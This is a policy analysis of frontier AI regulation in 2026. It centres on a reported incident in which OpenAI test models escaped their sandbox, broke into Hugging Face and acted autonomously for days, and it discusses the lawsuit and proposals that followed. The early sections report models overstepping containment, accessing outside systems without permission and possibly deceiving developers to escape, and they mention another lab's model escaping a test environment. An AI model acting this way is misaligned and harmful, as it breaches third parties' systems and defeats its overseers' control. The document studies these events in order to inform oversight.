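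A model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems. A single break-in is weak evidence that a model can do this, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, accepted that the phrase about severity left room for dispute. The second is to devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The incident fits this second description better, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether the strategy was new and whether Hugging Face was protected well enough to count.

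OpenAI later described Astra as the first model it had rated Critical, which means it had not given that rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of several models involved in the attack. That judgement may be right, since GPT-5.6 Sol might not have managed the attack without the other models. But outsiders who thought the threshold had been met could not make OpenAI explain why it disagreed.

The attack also revived the dispute from February. OpenAI had said that its misalignment safeguards were necessary only for a model that was both dangerous at hacking and autonomous. It rated GPT-5.6 as High, and the models in the attack reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. The attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, because that was a different model. But it makes OpenAI's narrower reading a much weaker defence for the later models, although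 the company could still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment".

Even if OpenAI should have halted development, it may not have broken California's SB 53. OpenAI's promise to halt is in its Preparedness Framework, which by July was not the document it had named as its framework under that law. The Frontier Governance Framework uses the same definition for its highest cyber tier, but there OpenAI promises only not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

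### Why nobody had to report it

The attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules because it caused no injury or catastrophic harm, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED also reports that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

The lack of serious harm is the stronger reason. The exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. If the models had also deceived OpenAI to escape, the state could have argued that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have needed to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

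OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so staying silent would have been difficult. A similar escape that did not reach another company might never become public. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law before asking the state to strengthen it.

### California's lawsuit

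On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His first claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. International Business Times UK reports that the complaint covers much more than Hugging Face. For example, it alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

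Bonta's office says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California calls the company's safety promises deceptive in its complaint. OpenAI also allegedly ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

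None of these four accounts mentions a claim under SB 53 or says that the state relies on either of OpenAI's frameworks. The complaint may still use a breach of SB 53 as one of the "unlawful" practices, which the Unfair Competition Law would allow in principle. The frameworks could also be evidence of what OpenAI told the public. In the Frontier Governance Framework, for instance, the company says it runs models in isolated environments with restricted access to the outside by default.

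Bonta probably chose the older laws because they let him avoid the arguments about OpenAI's wording. Under SB 53 he would have to show that the attack counted as a reportable incident, that OpenAI broke a particular promise in its framework, or that it made a false statement about catastrophic risk. A nuisance claim depends on the danger itself, so OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't decide the outcome. Similarly, the FDA relied on general manufacturing rules in the Huahai case because the company's specification had no limit for NDMA.

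The older laws also offer different remedies. Under SB 53, a developer that violates its framework can be fined, whereas Bonta is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so incidents that OpenAI reported, two defendants would owe about $400,000 between them, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it instead counted one for each person who read a misleading statement, and there were 100,000 of them, each defendant would owe $250 million.

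OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It cites the technical and independent reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, and says it will keep working with the attorney general. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents. Anthropic has also disclosed that a model escaped a test environment, which gives some support to OpenAI's point about its rivals. But that point doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing.

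As of 17 November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law or created a public nuisance. If the case goes to trial, a judge may have to decide whether OpenAI's testing was safe enough, a judgement that OpenAI has so far made for itself. But the judge could rule on both claims without deciding what the disputed clause about autonomy means or whether OpenAI should have published its tiers.

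## Proposals for thresholds and checks set outside the AI developer

In its lawsuit, California asks a judge to assess OpenAI's testing months after the testing went wrong. Most proposals from lawmakers and AI companies in 2026 would involve an outsider earlier. Some would let a government, or the developers as a group, choose the threshold. Others would make the developer ask permission to train or release a model. Still others would leave those decisions to the developer but have an outsider check its work.

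### A risk limit from the government

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds for AI. Choosing an acceptable risk means deciding how much a human life is worth, how much future generations matter, and how cautious to be when the probabilities are unknown. Companies already make these choices implicitly each time they release a model, although other people would bear most of any harm.

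Under this scheme, a government could set the risk threshold and let each developer work out a capability threshold from it. As an invented example, suppose that no model may add more than 10 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer then builds a *risk model*, which sets out the steps to such an attack. The attackers must form a plan, acquire a germ, grow it, prepare it for use and release it. If 10 groups try each year, and each has a 10 per cent chance of completing any one step, a group completes all five once in 100,000 attempts on average. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 1 in 10,000.

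An AI model that doubles a group's chance of completing one step also doubles its chance of completing all five.

| Steps at which the model doubles success | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Two | 4 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Three | 8 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 |
| Four | 16 in 10,000 | 15 in 10,000 |

The limit is 10 in 10,000, so a model reaches the capability threshold if it doubles success at four steps. A developer can test for this doubling by giving volunteers harmless versions of each task, whereas nobody can directly measure the yearly chance of an attack.

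The result depends heavily on the guesses behind it. If 20 groups try each year instead of 10, a model that helps with three steps adds 14 in 10,000 and exceeds the limit. If each group has a 15 per cent chance at each step instead of 10, the difference compounds over all five steps and makes the starting risk 7.6 times as high. A model that helps with only two steps would then exceed the limit.

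Koessler and colleagues explain why such guesses are poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody has all the relevant information, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. Companies also have a reason to underestimate the risk. One remedy they suggest is to have separate assessors estimate each step, which makes it harder for any one assessor to skew the overall estimate. Koessler and colleagues would treat the result as one consideration among several. Crossing the risk threshold might, for example, trigger further tests or require the company to notify a regulator that could veto the release.

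Evidence since 2024 has not made the estimates much firmer. Anthropic's large laboratory trial on biological weapons gave ambiguous results, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Governments also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, under which a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. A government has more right than a company to choose between such figures, but its choice may still be poorly justified.

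### Limits agreed between developers

OpenAI would rather have developers agree on common thresholds. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that no developer would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word or part of a word, where a lower figure means better predictions. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

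OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, argues that shared standards would stop careful developers from losing ground to careless ones. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals were working to comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

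This answers Anthropic's complaint that a company can't safely pause alone, but the industry as a whole would still set its own limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* relays the objection that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model will also look more capable if its developer tests it on children's stories instead of research papers, and OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code that outsiders can't check.

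### Permission to train or release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies need approval for a medicine. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act are less sweeping, but all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The government could therefore block a model that stays within its developer's own safety threshold.

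Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to license the companies too. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter smaller ones. Companies would need reapproval every ten years, and executives would certify safety each quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities before release. Her proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company", so a bank that trains its own model can't tell whether it would need a charter.

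Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go furthest. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, reports that the bills would pause work on systems above 10^25 operations until a federal review process is running, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. They would use a compute threshold to ban work, while Koessler and colleagues would use one only as a first filter.

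A licence needed only for release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing some of the models involved. In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the authorities should be able to block training and internal use as well as release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.

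The wait would matter most if AI made development much faster. A 60-day wait would lengthen a 120-day development cycle by half, to 180 days, but if automation had cut the cycle to 15 days, the same wait would make it five times as long, at 75 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it will still use the new model for safety and security research. An inspector might struggle to enforce the distinction between that research and other uses, since a tool that finds faults in a model's training could also help to build a better model.

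Anthropic's draft federal bill, which it had shared with Congress by early November, would give the government less power than Amodei's essay suggests. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The judge could act only on a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Requiring a judge's approval protects the developer from an arbitrary official, but the department might not be able to prove a near-term risk until very late.

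In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects to the premise that careful companies can make the risk acceptably small, and says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law modelled on the best current practice would approve models that are still too dangerous.

The main weakness of approval is that officials must decide what to approve. An official who accepts one model and rejects another is applying a threshold, even if it is unwritten, and will have to rely on the same unreliable estimates as the developer. Approval can also create false confidence, as it did when NRC inspectors accepted Edison's evaluation at San Onofre.

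### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these documents would become safety cases like those used at nuclear sites. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and offers initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The company says it is working on a framework to codify the guidelines.

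A safety case requires a developer to explain how its evidence supports its conclusion, so a reviewer can find the weakest step in the argument. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, and somebody still has to decide which risks are unacceptable. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation can reject a nuclear operator's safety case. If only OpenAI's managers could reject OpenAI's safety case, the company would document its reasoning better but would be as free as before to decide which risks to accept.

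*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases for deploying a system. A safety case for training is harder to make, because the model keeps changing and the developer can't test the final version before training starts. The developer could argue instead that its containment will hold whatever the model learns, for example because the model has no internet connection and a monitor can stop the run. OpenAI's containment failed in July, so a reviewer would want good evidence for that claim. The developer could also pause training at fixed points to test the model and update the case, which would catch more surprises but slow the run.

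### Auditors and embedded evaluators

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on outside checks of AI, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence, record-keeping and reporting of results. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers.

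SB 813 does not require developers to hire a designated organisation (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada*, 2026). A developer that did hire one would presumably pay it, and could choose another the next year. Even if the organisation told the developer that the developer's threshold was reckless, SB 53 would still allow the developer to keep it.

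AB 1405 mainly concerns who may audit. The law or contract behind each audit will determine whether a registered auditor can judge the threshold itself. The annual audit in Illinois, for example, covers only compliance. The client will probably pay the auditor and be able to replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. A register could weaken that incentive if the state removes auditors who are too lenient.

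The White House accord of 29 September is not legally enforceable, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies that signed it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and other press reports. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The companies presumably also pay the auditors and can dismiss them. If an auditor criticised a company's threshold, the company could ignore the criticism without breaking any law. The accord's advantage is speed, since the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028.

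*Embedded evaluators* would work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They could see a worrying test result on the day it arrived and notice if the company raised its threshold the following week, whereas an auditor who comes once a year sees the records the company kept. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants evaluators to examine both the content of a company's safety measures and how it carries them out, which seems broad enough to include the threshold. The authorities would have the power to block a model.

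Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). As long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end the evaluators' access, even if someone else pays them. If the company pays them, they will also be in much the same position as the Boeing employees who certified Boeing's designs for the FAA. A government agency that charged developers a fee and employed the evaluators itself would remove both problems, but it would have to compete with AI companies for the same specialists.

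Baker Botts describes an intermediate arrangement in Anthropic's draft bill. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer regularly. They would have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours, which would give them a legal duty to someone other than the company they were reviewing.

### The suspicion about OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These changes would help close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but they would not let the state judge developers' thresholds.

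Some people suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) that the extra staff, technology and committees could create a "moat" around established developers. He still accepts that the safeguards may be necessary. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it was lobbying for fewer state requirements and warned Newsom that early-stage teams often can't absorb the costs that large firms can.

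Suppose the monitoring costs $50 million a year. That is 0.25 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 50 per cent for one that takes in $100 million. But SB 53 requires frameworks only from developers with revenue above $500 million, for which the monitoring would cost less than 10 per cent of revenue. If the new duty had the same revenue threshold, it would fall mainly on OpenAI's large rivals, which can afford it. The suspicion would be stronger if the duty also covered smaller frontier developers.

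In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would apply to a small group of well-resourced laboratories and not to start-ups. That weakens the charge that it is trying to keep newcomers out. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI's conduct over the original bill, welcomed its public statement that a model can be dangerous before release. California can judge the amendment by whether it would reveal incidents like July's, whatever OpenAI's motive.

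### Congress and the states

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a frontier AI law. The main proposals differ on who could stop a model and whether states could set stricter rules.

| Proposal | Form | Who could stop a model | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Federal government, which must approve each release | Would survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Federal government | Would survive |
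| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Outline of changes to a House bill | Federal government | Would survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Some would fall |

The last column concerns *pre-emption*, where a federal law overrides state law. The technology industry has long wanted this. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group, argues that companies need one standard across all 50 states and that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. His group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The argument for a single standard is also weaker for frontier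 safety than for AI in general, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's text.

Attempts to pre-empt state AI laws have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze.

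The pair's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. It would have stopped states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that reversed this. It would make federal law a minimum and let states keep any law that was more protective. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

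Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective under a federal floor. Suppose the federal law required developers to report deaths within 72 hours, while a state allowed 15 days but also required reports of break-ins that hurt nobody. The state's law would be looser on the deadline but stricter on what counts as an incident, and a company could argue in court that it should be struck down.

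Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which improves the prospects of a law that sets a floor. But their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain.
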